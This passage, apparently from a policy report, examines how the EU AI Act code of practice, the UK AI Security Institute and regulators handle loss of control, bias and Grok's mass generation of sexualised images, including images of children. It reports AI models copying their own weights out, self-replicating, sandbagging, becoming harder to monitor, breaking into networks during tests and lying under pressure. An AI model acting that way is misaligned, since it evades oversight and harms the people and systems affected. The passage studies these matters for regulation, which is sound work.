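Some discrimination may also get worse as models improve. CDT cites 2024 research in which larger models understood African-American English better than smaller ones did but were more prejudiced against it.

CDT describes in detail a gap in the argument that other laws cover these risks. The Act's fundamental rights duties mostly apply to AI systems, such as a finished hiring tool, and many products built on a general-purpose model are not high-risk. Even the maker of a high-risk tool has to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by providing technical information, and it usually can't retrain the underlying model. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million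 monthly users in the EU, and the Digital Markets Act requires no assessment of fundamental rights.

After the drafters made this argument, the EU also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, so for now the Act does not require anyone to test hiring or welfare tools for discrimination.

Other critics wanted fewer required risks. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, objected in its comments, *EU AI Act*, that the selected risks would shut out smaller developers and researchers. This concern is fair for some of the four risks, because a small laboratory could run a bias test on pairs of CVs far more easily than it could study whether its model helps people make weapons.

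### What a signatory must produce for loss of control

Signatories must complete a full assessment before putting a model on the market. They identify the risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, signatories add safeguards and repeat the process. The risks they identify must include loss of control, since it is one of the four the code specifies.

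The company writes scenarios of how control could fail. For example, an AI agent might copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a server outside the company. The company then gathers evidence that does not depend on its own model, such as research papers, past incidents and forecasts.

The model evaluations come next. The code lists 14 capabilities and 10 propensities as possible sources of systemic risk, and researchers have since used these lists to classify the questions in existing benchmarks. The capabilities most relevant to loss of control include evading human oversight, self-replicating and recognising when the model is being evaluated. The relevant propensities include seeking power, resisting changes to the model's goals and colluding with other models.

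The code requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations that bring out as much of the model's ability as realistic users or attackers could. Testers must also try to prevent sandbagging. Where appropriate, they need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Under the code, at least 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must take part unless the model is similar to or safer than one already judged acceptable, or the company has searched and found nobody qualified.

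However, the code does not explicitly require a propensity evaluation for loss of control. Evaluations must assess the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", where affordances are things like the tools it can use. A literal reading of "and/or" would let a company test whether a model can escape without testing whether it tends to try. The AI Office could still object, because the methods must be appropriate for the risk.

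The company must then estimate the probability and severity of the harm, either in figures or with a rating such as "moderate". Allowing ratings makes sense for a risk with no reliable statistics, but it makes two companies' estimates hard to compare.

To decide whether the risk is acceptable, the company has to define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. It must leave a safety margin for errors such as weak testing. Suppose a company's next tier begins when a model can copy itself to an outside server in 10% of staged attempts, and a new model succeeds in 6%. If better tools could double that rate, the margin is too small. But the code doesn't specify how large the margin should be or where the tiers should begin. Providers of high-risk systems have similar freedom under Article 9.

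All this goes into a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must give the reasons the risk is acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It must describe the evaluations and their results, include any available reports from outside evaluators, and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also disclose any decline in how well people can follow the model's written reasoning, if that decline affects how well the safeguards work. OpenAI found a problem of this kind in GPT-6 Astra.

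The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, with only the redactions that national security laws require. The company must usually update the report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable.

### What a signatory must produce for discrimination

A company that lists discrimination as a possible systemic risk must then decide whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. It never has to make this decision for loss of control. If discrimination meets all three criteria, the company must carry out nearly the same assessment as for loss of control, but otherwise most of the work stops.

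| Output | Loss of control | Discrimination, if systemic | Discrimination, if not systemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model evaluations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Estimate of probability and severity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Acceptance criteria | Measurable tiers | Measurable tiers, or other criteria if tiers are unsuitable | No |
| Model Report | Results and reasons for accepting the risk | Results and reasons for accepting the risk | A description of how the company identified its risks |
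| Serious incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the code, a company can decide that discrimination is not a systemic risk without running the test that might show otherwise. The code requires full evaluations only for risks that the company has already identified as systemic, but the research on African-American English suggests that a company might need to test its model to find out whether prejudice increases with capability. The code does list "discriminatory bias" among the 10 propensities that could be sources of systemic risk, but a company that finds no systemic risk from it has no duty to measure it.

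Outside evaluators don't fill this gap, because they test for the risks the company has identified. The public may not see the company's reasoning either. Signatories only have to publish summaries of their reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

Incident reporting covers rights more fully. If a model's involvement leads to a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, the signatory must report it within 15 days of learning of the model's role, even if it had decided that the risk wasn't systemic. The limit is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death. The signatory still has to notice the breach, which is hard when an employer three steps removed from it rejects a job applicant.

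For loss of control, the five-day reporting deadline applies if a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. If a model ignores an instruction to shut down but causes no harm, the company would not have to file an incident report, because this is not on the list of incidents that must be reported. It might still have to treat the event as a near miss and update its Model Report.

### Who signed

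Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic committed to sign the code, and Meta refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.

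A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act, so Meta has to show in some other way that it assesses and reduces systemic risks. A company that signs gets a detailed procedure that the AI Office already accepts as a way to comply, but its omissions also become easier to spot.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office supervised developers mainly through technical discussions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, calls its approach then "very cooperative". The Office's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations and require companies to reduce risks, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any company with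 turnover above €500 million.

The AI Office also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on general-purpose models to report the models' developers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The second channel could help uncover discrimination, because the maker of a hiring tool may find a bias that the model's developer never measured.

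In August, the office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 developers, with separate sets of questions on safety and copyright, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. Mätzler reports that the office also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55, which the code's safety chapter is meant to help them fulfil.

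Commission officials have since emphasised loss of control. Asked about AI agents that had broken into outside systems, spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September 11 that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Virkkunen said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). In November, the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, Uuk reports.

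*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches in these cases. The code is clearer about timing, because its signatories agreed to assess systemic risks during development as well as after release.

### Can the AI Office check what companies declare?

In November 2026, three policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them, including claims about computing power and evaluation results. They also wanted the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. According to Uuk's summary,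 they said this would benefit European companies too.

Companies can answer that the code already requires more than self-declaration. It requires unredacted reports and, in most cases, outside evaluators, and it lets the AI Office ask for more test samples. OpenAI has also agreed to let four outside organisations assess its safety work. Developers have a legitimate reason to keep some details confidential, because a full account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers as well as regulators.

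The five samples from each evaluation help an official understand what the company tested, but they can't confirm a reported failure rate. Even if none of the five shows a failure, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 45%. By the rule of three, an official who wants to confirm a rate below 1% needs about 300 samples with no failures. The official would also have to trust that the company picked them at random, or run the test independently.

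Repeating even a few companies' evaluations would require specialists and a great deal of computing power. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain has campaigned for stronger enforcement, so its estimate is not neutral.

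More staff at the AI Office would help most with loss of control, because every signatory has to submit results on it that an official can try to reproduce. If a company has decided that discrimination is not a systemic risk, there may be no results to check. The office would have to challenge that decision first, or use its access to the model to run the bias tests itself.

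## The UK AI Security Institute and the exclusion of bias from its remit

The UK government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to run its own tests on advanced AI models, with a remit that included bias and discrimination. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. The institute published test results before and after the announcement, so outsiders can check how much the new definition of harm changed its testing.

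### The 2023 remit

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched the institute at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to "humanity losing control of AI completely".

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) named four areas for early tests: capabilities that criminals or terrorists could misuse, societal impacts, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Societal impacts covered psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation and persuasion, biased outputs and reasoning, effects on democracy and trust in institutions, and systemic discrimination. The institute expected to study some of these after a model's release, using incident reports and data on how people used the model.

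The institute was not a regulator, and it would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for a release. Ministers gave two main reasons for having a government evaluator: it would be free of commercial pressure, and only governments hold the sensitive knowledge needed for national security tests. The first reason applies to bias as much as to weapons, but the second does not.

### Two bias tests

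In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) described two bias tests it had run for the summit. One repeated an earlier academic study of stereotypes in image generators, using newer and more varied models. Image quality had improved, but the stereotypes persisted. When asked for "a poor white person", some models still drew mostly non-white faces.

The institute designed the other test itself. Researchers wrote profiles of teenagers and had a language model act as each teenager's friend and recommend a career. They varied the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations to see whether the advice changed. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4%. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%. If we apply New York's formula for hiring tools, the impact ratio for the diplomat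 recommendation is 0.14, far below the four-fifths threshold.

This was a good design because it changed one characteristic at a time and measured something that could affect a person's earnings. But the institute gave figures for only one example, and it cautioned that its summit demonstrations were not meant as robust research. That example concerned social class, which British equality law does not protect. The institute published no figures for sex, a protected characteristic that the test also covered.

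### How the remit narrowed in 2024

Bias had never been central to the UK government's plans. Before the summit, the government said the talks would focus on misuse and loss of control, and it left bias, discrimination and misinformation to other international forums.

The institute's own priorities soon moved the same way. *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) defined societal impacts as the effects of interacting with AI and the kinds of tasks people use it for, without mentioning bias. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, had hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its work on societal impacts. The institute said it would build on its bias tests but focus particularly on "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning effects on people's minds and beliefs. In May 2024 it published its first technical results on leading models, which covered cyberattacks, chemistry, biology,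 AI agents and safeguards.

Bias remained within the scope of the UK AI Security Institute's grants. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reports that the institute had invited applications on societal harms, including the risk that AI in transport or emergency services would reinforce existing biases.

### The renaming

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The 2023 list of tests had not included freedom of speech, so excluding it did not remove any planned test.

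The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study crimes such as fraud and the production of child sexual abuse images. These crimes harm individuals, usually without causing a catastrophe, so "security" covers more than catastrophic risk. The crimes differ from most discrimination in that somebody intends the harm.

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said its focus had been on security "from the start". Ten days later, in the written statement to Parliament *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". He said his department dealt with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a funding competition, and through its work on AI assurance, which helps organisations check the systems they adopt. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee,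 Kyle (2025) presented the exclusion as bringing the institute "into line with public expectations".

Kyle was wrong to say "always", because the 2023 remit named biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and the institute had tested for bias and published a result. Hogarth had also described its first major project in 2024 as a "sociotechnical evaluation" of AI systems. But Kyle also told Parliament that the institute's work "doesn't centre on" deciding what counts as bias, which was accurate by 2025.

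Kyle's claim that the department handled bias elsewhere is only a partial answer. A funding competition can help organisations fix their own tools, and assurance can help a buyer choose one. But as Kyle described them, neither involves testing the most advanced models before release, which developers had agreed to let the institute do. The AI Security Institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office, leaving the department that was supposed to cover the work on bias it had dropped.

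### The objections

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he said it was unclear whether anyone still had a plan to address such harms. He cited scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI.

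The institute would probably not have prevented the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, because it tests advanced general-purpose models, not software that a tax office builds for itself. Birtwistle's argument gets stronger as public bodies adopt general-purpose models, since the institute could then use one test to warn many of them.

Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now, raised a different objection and did not mention bias. She partly welcomed the change because the institute might now examine the dangers of using advanced AI in defence. But she worried that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would lead to systems being approved before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators insulated from industry partnerships. On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its Claude models in public services.

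The institute's later record on independence is mixed. It has reported finding ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, a result that reflects badly on developers. But its main 2025 report does not name the models, so a buyer can't use it to avoid the weakest ones. Many of its 2026 publications do name the models tested.

### What the institute tested before and after

The table lists the main subjects of the institute's published research. It includes demonstrations and user studies as well as formal tests of models.

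| Subject | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Help for novices, hacking skills | Longer attacks, simulated company networks |
| Chemistry and biology | Scientific knowledge | Laboratory assistance, safeguards for biological models |
| Safeguards | Jailbreaks | Jailbreaks, developers' monitoring systems |
| Loss of control | Agents that deceive users or act on their own | Self-replication, sandbagging, sabotage, escape from test environments |
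| Crime | Phishing, as part of other work | Fraud and cybercrime |
| Influence on people | Whether people want humanlike AI | Persuasion, election information, emotional reliance, sycophancy |
| Bias | Image stereotypes, career advice | None |

No title or summary in the AI Security Institute's list of posts from February 2024 to October 2026 mentions bias or discrimination. The list doesn't rule out unpublished tests. Institute staff wrote in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that they had until then shared results mainly within government and with AI companies.

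The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of tests on more than 30 systems. The best models' success rate on self-replication tasks, such as buying computing power or passing a bank's identity checks, rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. The tasks were simplified, and models struggled most with the later stages of copying themselves and staying in operation.

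The institute also searched more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests for sandbagging and found no model that wrote about deliberately underperforming without having been told to. By the rule of three, that puts the rate below about 0.11% if the automated monitor would have caught every case, but the institute accepts that models may sandbag in ways its monitors cannot detect.

Cyber tests have since become much harder. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

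### The social questions that survived

The institute still studies at least three of the six societal subjects in its 2023 remit. A team called Human Influence now studies manipulation and persuasion. The institute also studies psychological effects through research on emotional reliance, and effects on democracy through research on voters. It still covers privacy in part, having joined other countries in 2025 to test whether AI agents leak sensitive information. Its published tests no longer cover biased outputs or systemic discrimination.

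The institute also continued to study misinformation, which the government had paired with bias at the launch. In a survey of nearly 2,500 UK voters, 32% of chatbot users had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. The institute then compared chatbots with ordinary internet searches in randomised trials. Chatbots increased people's belief in accurate information and reduced their belief in misinformation about as much as searches did. In separate experiments, though, the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

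In a representative UK survey of 2,028 people, a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily. These figures measure use rather than harm, so they are not comparable with OpenAI's estimate of emotional reliance. The institute's longer studies come closer to measuring harm. Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* reports that people sought more AI companionship over time while enjoying it less, and that emotional conversations with AI brought no lasting benefit to their well-being.

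Gausen, who works at the institute, argues that this research fits a security remit because many other risks, including loss of control, can arise through a model's influence over people. For example, a model might persuade an employee to help it steal its own weights. Unequal career advice plays no comparable role in an attack or an escape. Persuasion experiments can therefore still fall within the institute's remit, but bias tests no longer do.

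### The American institute

The United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The Commerce Department told it to concentrate on demonstrable national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems.

The British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024, and kept working together after both institutes were renamed. According to the AI Security Institute, they assessed the cyber capabilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models.

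CAISI still tests for some political bias. In its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, it measured how often they repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives. CAISI included this test because a rival state might benefit from such bias. The test does not measure whether a model treats one group of Americans worse than another.

### Did the new name change the tests?

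The institute had largely moved away from bias before it was renamed. It had published its only known bias results a year before the renaming, and by May 2024 its technical tests did not cover bias. Meyer interpreted the revised mission as part of an effort to fall in line with President Trump, and that same week the UK had joined the US in declining to sign an international AI declaration in Paris. Such an effort may explain why ministers mentioned bias and free speech, but the institute's priorities had shifted well before Trump won the 2024 election.

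Meyer also thought the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on AI escaping human control. Kyle soon contradicted this in a statement to Parliament, citing risks "from the models themselves", and the institute has since published more on loss of control than before.

The announcement did create the criminal misuse team, and it turned a gap in the test programme into government policy. Before February 2025, Summerfield's team could have returned to the career advice test on its own initiative, but doing so afterwards would have contradicted a minister's public description of its job.

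The government can defend the exclusion on grounds of expertise, since few outsiders can safely test a model's knowledge of weapons, whereas a university can test career advice without security clearance. But bias tests would not have taken much computing power away from weapons testing. If a model recommends a career in 50% of replies to one group and 45% of replies to another, a tester needs about 1,600 replies for each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. An automated system can collect and score those replies with little computing power, though designing realistic profiles takes more effort.

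Kyle's wording hints at another defence, that a technical institute should not decide "what counts as bias and discrimination". Such decisions are political, as they were in Amsterdam, but the institute can report differences in how a model treats groups without making them. It already reports models' hacking ability without deciding how much is acceptable, and developers and ministers decide how to respond. It could have reported in the same way that a model recommended diplomacy to 93% of one group and 13% of another.

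## Grok's sexualised images and the limits of catastrophic-risk tests

The UK AI Security Institute's criminal misuse team studies crimes including the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. Ten months after the government announced the team, Grok, a mainstream chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI and offered on his social network, X, was making sexualised images of children in public. xAI's published safety framework had benchmarks and numerical limits, but none covered pictures of people.

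### From launch to restriction

On December 29, 2025, X gave users a feature for altering photographs of real people, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. People used it to undress women and children and put them in sexual poses, and the images appeared publicly on X. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that some of the images showed children being physically hurt. Musk joined in at first by reposting pictures of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis.

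X first responded by warning that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. On January 9, xAI limited editing existing images to paying customers, which Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* says "merely turned it into a premium feature". Five days later, X restricted edits that undress real people. Reuters has since reported that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the people shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

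### How many images

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. It used an AI tool to classify a sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made on X between December 29 and January 8. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images in the sample, or 65%, were sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million. CCDH put the number showing children at about 23,000, or one every 41 seconds.

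With a sample of this size, the sampling error on the 65% figure is within a percentage point. The figure for children is less certain, because 23,000 out of 4.6 million means only about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and a few dozen misjudged ages would move the estimate further.

The 3 million figure depends more on how CCDH defined a sexualised image than on how it sampled. CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed a sexual position, bodily fluids, or revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. CCDH did not look at the prompts, so the 3 million include invented people as well as real ones, and some real people may have consented. Vergnolle describes all 23,000 images of children as child sexual abuse material, but some may not meet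 a legal definition narrower than CCDH's.

*The New York Times* estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or 200,000 a day. CCDH estimated almost 2 million sexualised images of women in 11 days, or about 180,000 a day. The daily rates are similar, but neither estimate shows how many real women Grok undressed.

### What xAI tested for

In August 2025, xAI (2025) issued a *Risk Management Framework* that covered two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control. On December 30, the day after the editing feature appeared, xAI (2025) updated the framework and renamed it the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, but kept the same benchmarks and limits.

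| Risk | Benchmarks | Limit for release |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Three public tests of hazardous knowledge and laboratory skill, and a private set of questions | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in the private set |
| Cyberattacks | Hacking challenges and multiple-choice questions | None |
| Loss of control | MASK, which checks whether a model lies under pressure, and a test for flattery | Dishonest in fewer than half of MASK cases |
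| Sexual images of real people | None | None |

The August version focused on events that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The December version adopted the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. Sexualised images don't meet either definition, regardless of how many Grok generates. xAI said Grok's automated filters screened for weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism.

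Adding sexualised images to the existing limits would not have worked either, because a failure rate that a company tolerates in a small set of test questions can cause widespread harm on a social network. If Grok had complied with just under 1 in 20 requests to undress someone, it would have passed a test modelled on xAI's limit for weapons questions, but a million requests would still have produced nearly 50,000 images.

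### A gap in scope and a broken rule

xAI's framework did contain one rule that reached beyond catastrophes. Under its "basic refusal policy", xAI trained and instructed its public models to turn down any request that was clearly meant to further a crime that could seriously harm other people. Making sexual images of children is a serious crime in most countries, so the policy should have stopped at least the clearest cases. A request to put an adult in a bikini is harder to classify, because it may not be illegal everywhere and the user's intent may not be obvious.

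xAI also promised to watch how the public used Grok on X and to respond rapidly to the risks in its framework. It presented Grok's presence on X as a safety advantage, since anyone could see and criticise the model's replies. In this case the evidence was on xAI's sister platform from the start, yet the first restriction took 11 days. xAI could argue that the promise covered only weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but that would confirm how narrow the framework was.

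The documents therefore support both explanations. The benchmarks and limits did not cover undressing people in photographs, so Grok could pass every one and still do it. Grok also broke a general rule that xAI had already written, and no published test checked whether it followed that rule for images. xAI may have run private tests, but if so, they did not stop the launch or prevent Grok from producing large numbers of sexualised images.

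A threshold for such images might not have been enough, since xAI did not keep to one it already had. A week after issuing its August framework, xAI announced a coding model that was dishonest in 71.9% of MASK cases, well above the framework's limit of half. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on LessWrong, quotes the company's reasons for the release, including that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities and was intended for programming. xAI also seems to have had few people to apply its rules. Vergnolle cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users.

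xAI revised its framework again after the scandal. The version that xAI (2026) put into effect on June 30, 2026 has four main risk domains, the same four that the EU code of practice specifies. xAI acknowledges that these risks can affect fundamental rights and says it may assess others, but it still has no domain for intimate images. Six months after Grok's best-known failure, the framework had grown to match the EU's list of systemic risks and still left out what had gone wrong.

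### What each regulator has to show

Several existing laws already applied to the images, but they require different evidence.

| Law | What the authority examines | Position |
|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Whether X protected people in Britain from illegal content | Ofcom was deciding the case in October 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks from its service | Undecided on December 3, 2026 |
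| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Whether X handled people's personal data lawfully | Investigation open by March 2026 |

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened its investigation in January. It can fine X up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In October, Ofcom said it was deciding whether X had met its duties. It had found that some users who had not verified their age could see pornography on X, and the company changed its systems. Ofcom then narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of reports and complaints. To judge these, it needs records of what X removed, how quickly, and what happened when people complained, and a benchmark score for Grok would be little help.

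Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, X must assess the systemic risks of its service each year and reduce them. Vergnolle read X's three reports and found that none assessed Grok. X's discussion of protecting minors dealt mostly with keeping them off parts of the platform, and X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it in the reports.

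On December 3, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the severity and probability of scam advertisements and had done too little to stop them (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The finding came more than two and a half years after the Commission opened proceedings, and a final decision can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In a similar case against X, the Commission would have to establish the same two kinds of failure. X's silence about Grok should make the failure to assess risk fairly easy to prove, provided the Commission can show that Grok belonged in the reports.

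A picture of an identifiable person is personal data, so a data protection authority can ask what legal basis the company had for altering it, without proving that the risk was systemic or that the image was criminal. *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) reports that investigations of X under the GDPR began almost immediately.

In the United States, state officials can use consumer protection law, as eight states did against OpenAI. In a case against xAI, they could compare what its staff knew in the first days of January with the company's promise to monitor Grok and respond rapidly. The Federal Trade Commission has concentrated on how quickly platforms take images down, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Three jurisdictions, two weeks*. Fast removal limits how far an image spreads, but the system that made it can produce another in seconds.

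### The EU ban on nudifiers

The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act ban AI systems that generate such images. The European Parliament approved the amendments in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to European Parliament Research. The ban took effect on December 2, too late to apply to the images Grok generated in January.

Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the operative text. It prohibits AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban in either of two situations:

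- It intends the system to make such material.
- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. The Act does not count people who use AI for purely personal reasons as deployers, so national criminal law has to deal with most individual users. The UK also applies criminal law to toolmakers. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) is guidance for police on new offences covering nudification tools.

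Companies that break the EU ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower maximum for small firms. *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports that the Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms.

The ban is narrower than CCDH's definition. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) excludes realistic pictures of partly nude adults if their intimate parts stay covered and the picture shows no explicit sexual activity, so the ban would not cover many of the bikini images that Grok made of women. The person must also be identifiable. In Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*, the women's rights advocate Belén Luna Sanz says this condition sets a significantly higher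 bar for protecting victims.

### What a provider would have to test

The law's wording implies several tests, although it prescribes none. A provider of a general image tool must first check whether an ordinary user can repeatedly obtain prohibited material. If so, it has to measure how well its safeguards work, including against foreseeable attempts to get round them. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. A provider therefore has to keep its results and compare them with what its competitors achieve. It must also correct misuse that users report, so it should measure how long a fix takes.

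Suppose a provider makes 3,000 realistic attempts using photographs of consenting adults, and the system blocks them all. By the rule of three, the failure rate is below about 0.1%. If users make a million such attempts, the system could still produce about 1,000 prohibited images. Neither the text nor the preamble settles whether that counts as reliable prevention. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

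Tests for child sexual abuse material are harder to run, because making it can be a crime even for a tester. The ban has an exception where national law provides a defence, but a company operating in 27 countries can't assume it has a defence in all of them. A safer approach is to count refusals with image generation switched off and test the filters separately. That gives weaker evidence about the complete system, since a flaw may appear only when its parts work together.

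A provider should also count the legitimate requests that its safeguards block, such as requests for medical simulations, because otherwise a system that refuses every picture of a person would get a perfect score.

Anyone who downloads an openly released model can remove its safeguards. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch argued in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) that developers who take reasonable precautions should not be liable when others bypass them. The final law is partly in line with this, since it excludes results that require significant technical modification and takes into account how a model is released. Evaluators will have to decide how much effort counts as significant.

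### A ban or a duty to assess risk?

Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another prohibition when it had not vigorously enforced its existing laws. The Digital Services Act already gave the Commission grounds to act, and a new law can't make up for a regulator that is slow or under political pressure.

The ban is much easier for an evaluator to test, though. X could write "low risk" in a report without sending Grok a single request, and the Commission would then have to argue about whether the report should have covered Grok. Under the ban, an official can try the product. If it repeatedly produces prohibited images for an ordinary user, that is strong evidence against the provider, whatever its risk assessment concluded. The law defines the harm in terms of rights and then applies a product-safety test to the safeguards, so nobody has to show that the images are a catastrophe or decide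 how many are acceptable on average. Officials and providers can still disagree over words such as "adequate" and "reliably", but they will be arguing about measured failures.

The ban's drawback is that legislators wrote it after the damage was done. Only a duty to assess risk could have required X to examine the editing feature before December 29, and only such a duty can cover the next harmful feature that no law yet names. The women Grok depicted in bikinis also have more to gain from the Digital Services Act and data protection law than from the new ban.

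## AI agents that broke into real systems during tests

AI agents broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, and some of the break-ins went unnoticed for months, unlike Grok's images, which were public from the first day. The agents ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off their models' usual cyber safeguards to measure how capable the models were, and relied on isolation from the internet to keep the tests harmless.

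### Anthropic's four incidents

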